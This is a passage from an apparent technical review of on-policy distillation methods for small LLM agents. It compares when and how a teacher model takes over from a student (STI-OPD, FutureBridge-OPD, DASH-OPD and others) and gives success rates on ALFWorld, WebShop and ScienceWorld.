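The weighting corrects only the choice of token at a given point in the text, not the histories that the teacher has altered. After a takeover, the student continues from text and surroundings that it might never have produced alone, and the loss treats these situations as if the student had produced them. The responses that the student keeps are also a biased sample. In the example, only 4% of them would contain the right token, compared with 10% of the student's proposals. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

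The results are strong all the same. This table gives success rates for a 1.7B student with a 4B teacher. The ALFWorld column is the plain average over six types of task:

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 62.8% | 26.1% |
| Student before training | 20.7% | 6.3% |
| Plain distillation | 41.7% | 17.1% |
| STI-OPD | 66.0% | 27.5% |
| STI-OPD with k1 instead of k3 | 62.1% | 23.8% |
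| STI-OPD without importance weights | 59.0% | 21.5% |
| STI-OPD with a forward-KL loss | 63.3% | 23.1% |
| STI-OPD with takeovers whenever s > 1 | 61.7% | 23.2% |

A student that copies the teacher's responses directly minimises the forward KL divergence. Removing the importance weights reduced performance the most on ScienceWorld and on five of the six types of ALFWorld task. On the sixth type, tasks with two objects, switching to k1 reduced performance more, although Liu and colleagues write that removing the weights had the largest effect on all six.

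The weights also seem to preserve the student's existing abilities. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the 1.7B student scored 71.3 before training, 74.3 after STI-OPD and 65.7 after the version with forward KL.

The comparison with fixed thresholds is less clear. Thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 all did worse than the coin toss, and 1 did best of the three. But scores in the sample attempts that Liu and colleagues print range from about 0.16 to 1.08. With those scores, a threshold of 1 would hardly ever trigger a takeover, while the coin toss would trigger one on 14% to 52% of turns. The versions may therefore differ in how much help they give as well as in how they decide when to give it.

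One of those samples, from later in training, shows the student finishing a 21-turn task with no takeover. Even at the lowest score listed, the chance of 21 turns in a row without a takeover is about 4%, so this attempt was lucky and not typical of the method.

### Testing a correction before training on it

UOPD, MAESTRO and STI-OPD are all based on the assumption that a takeover helps wherever the teacher and student disagree. Chen, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026), using 1,000 failed attempts at tasks in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. They replayed each attempt up to the turn with the greatest disagreement, inserted one response from the teacher and let the student finish. The outcome improved in 30.9% of attempts, compared with 5.7% when they picked the turn at random.

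But 19.0% of the attempts got worse. This figure covers only WebShop and ScienceWorld, which give partial credit, because a failed attempt in ALFWorld can't get worse. The study also left out successful attempts, so it doesn't show how often a takeover would spoil one.

Their method, FutureBridge-OPD, therefore tests each correction by what the student does next:

1. The student finishes an attempt, and the method finds the turn where its response was least plausible to the teacher.
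2. The environment goes back to that turn, the teacher responds once, and the student continues for three turns.
3. In this continuation and in the original one, the method counts the tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does.
4. If their share is larger after the correction, the teacher's response joins the training data. The test continuation does not.

For example, suppose the teacher gives a higher probability to 75 of 300 tokens in the original continuation and to 72 of 240 after the correction. The share rises from 25% to 30%, so the method keeps the correction.

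The student produces the continuation, which makes sense when the teacher supplies only one turn. But the test measures agreement with the teacher, not success, so a correction could fail even if it leads the student to a better plan of its own. The test is also noisy because it compares only one pair of continuations. Chen and colleagues prove that a worthless correction has at most an exp(−Km²/2) chance of showing an average gain of m or more over K pairs. For a gain of 5 points and one pair, this limit is 99.9%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 2,400 pairs, although the true chance of an error is probably much lower than the limit.

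With a 32B teacher and a 1.7B student, FutureBridge-OPD raised the success rate from 21.5% under plain distillation to 40.4% on ALFWorld, from 31.7% to 57.7% on WebShop, and from 2.0% to 6.8% on ScienceWorld. Part of this gain comes from a training schedule from an older method, TCOD, in which the student starts near the end of a successful attempt and takes on more of the task over time. That schedule alone gave success rates of 35.0%, 40.3% and 6.7%.

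Choosing the turn mattered more than testing the correction. In a separate comparison on ALFWorld, with a 4B student and an 8B teacher, the full method reached 74.1%. Without the test it reached 71.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between individual runs. With turns chosen at random it reached 62.3%. More than half of the corrections that passed the test came at the student's first turn, which again suggests that early help is the most useful.

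### Accumulated evidence, schedules and reflection words

In DASH-OPD, the method of Xia and colleagues, the teacher takes over once signs of trouble have built up. After each of the student's turns, the method computes the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities for the action, leaving out the reasoning. It converts the result to a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the same attempt, and adds that number to a running total that can't fall below zero. In a task of up to 30 turns, the teacher takes over when the total passes 3. If four turns score 0.8, 1.5, −0.4 and 1.3, the total goes 0.8, 2.3, 1.9, 3.2, and the teacher takes over after the fourth. The teacher also takes over if the student repeats an action or sees the same thing three times in a row.

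While the teacher acts, a second total grows as the teacher's actions become less surprising to the student. After a minimum of two turns, the student regains control once this total passes 1. This is the same idea as hysteresis in robot rules, with a separate measurement for each direction of handover.

DASH-OPD compares each turn with others in the same attempt, so a student that is equally lost throughout shows little sign of getting worse. The repetition check catches some of these cases.

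With a 1.7B student and a 30B teacher, DASH-OPD raised the success rate over plain distillation from 26.3% to 32.9% on ALFWorld and from 7.7% to 12.8% on ScienceWorld. When it acted on single turns instead of running totals, the rates fell to 28.8% and 10.3%. The WebShop success rates are less informative because they come from one attempt at each of only 100 test tasks, and DASH-OPD beat the next best method by a single task.

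Guided-OPD, from *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026), chooses at random whether the teacher or the student acts at each turn, without measuring anything. This is DAgger's original random choice applied to whole turns. The teacher's probability of acting falls to zero during training, so by the end the student works alone, as it will after training. In tests by Xia and colleagues on ALFWorld, Guided-OPD did slightly better than plain distillation with the 1.7B student and slightly worse with the 4B one. DASH-OPD made between 49% and 74% fewer switches of control than Guided-OPD.

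*Pass the Baton* (2026) presents Relay-OPD, in which the teacher takes over when its most likely next token is a reflection token, one that starts a re-examination of the work so far, and no such token is among the student's most likely choices. Relay-OPD treats this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. The teacher writes the reflection token and a fixed number of further paragraphs, up to a limited number of times per solution. If the number of paragraphs is set to zero, the teacher supplies only the reflection token. This trigger takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it misses any mistake after which the teacher wouldn't favor a reflection token.

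### What the triggers measure and what they cost

| Method | What triggers a takeover | Length of a takeover | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided-OPD | A schedule | One turn | The teacher's own turns |
| UOPD | Low teacher confidence in the proposed turn | One turn | Scoring each turn before the student acts |
| STI-OPD | k3 divergence, used as a probability | One turn | Scoring each turn before the student acts |
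| DASH-OPD | Growing disagreement about actions | At least two turns | Scoring each turn during the attempt |
| Relay-OPD | A missing reflection token | Fixed number of paragraphs | Checking the teacher's next token as the student writes |
| MAESTRO | Disagreement about likely tokens in a paragraph | More paragraphs for more disagreement | Comparing top tokens as the student writes |
| FutureBridge-OPD | Greatest disagreement, then a test of the correction | One turn | Replaying the attempt and running a second continuation |

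Most of these rules add little computation because plain distillation already scores the student's tokens. *UOPD* reports that its method took 11.5% longer than plain distillation on ALFWorld and 14.7% longer on WebShop. FutureBridge-OPD needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, so it can run in a simulated shop but not a real one. With the 1.7B student, each training step took about 40% longer than with the schedule it borrows, but less time than with plain distillation, because its students start partway through the task.

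Except for Guided-OPD, these are all versions of the action-difference rule, so they measure disagreement rather than lost reward. UOPD and STI-OPD also average over the whole response. Suppose one token in a 200-token turn is wrong, giving "drawer 2" instead of "drawer 1". If the teacher gives that token a probability of 1%, it lowers the average log-probability by only about 0.02, while an unusual but harmless style of reasoning can lower it far more. DASH-OPD reduces this problem by scoring only the action. Without this restriction, the 1.7B student's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 32.9% to 29.2%.

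Liu and colleagues compared four of the methods with the same number of takeovers for each, again with a 1.7B student and a 4B teacher:

| | ALFWorld, average of six task types | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| STI-OPD | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| FutureBridge-OPD | 58.7% | 18.7% |
| Guided-OPD | 50.7% | 13.1% |
| Relay-OPD | 46.3% | 14.6% |

This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Relay-OPD suits long mathematical solutions better than short actions. In the tests reported in *UOPD*, where the teachers had trained on the tasks, FutureBridge-OPD did about as well as plain distillation. Success rates from different papers also aren't comparable. On WebShop, Chen and colleagues count any purchase that earns more than half the available reward as a success, while *UOPD* counts only perfect ones.

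UOPD, MAESTRO, STI-OPD, FutureBridge-OPD and DASH-OPD all need the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out many of the strongest models because their owners provide only the generated text. The experiments used only Qwen models, with students of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and teachers of 4 to 32 billion. It is hard to tell from these results how the methods would work on larger students. FutureBridge-OPD's average lead over plain distillation fell from 16.6 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter student to 7.5 with a 4-billion-parameter one, but MAESTRO's rose from 4.2 points at 0.6 billion to 5.9 at 1.7 billion.
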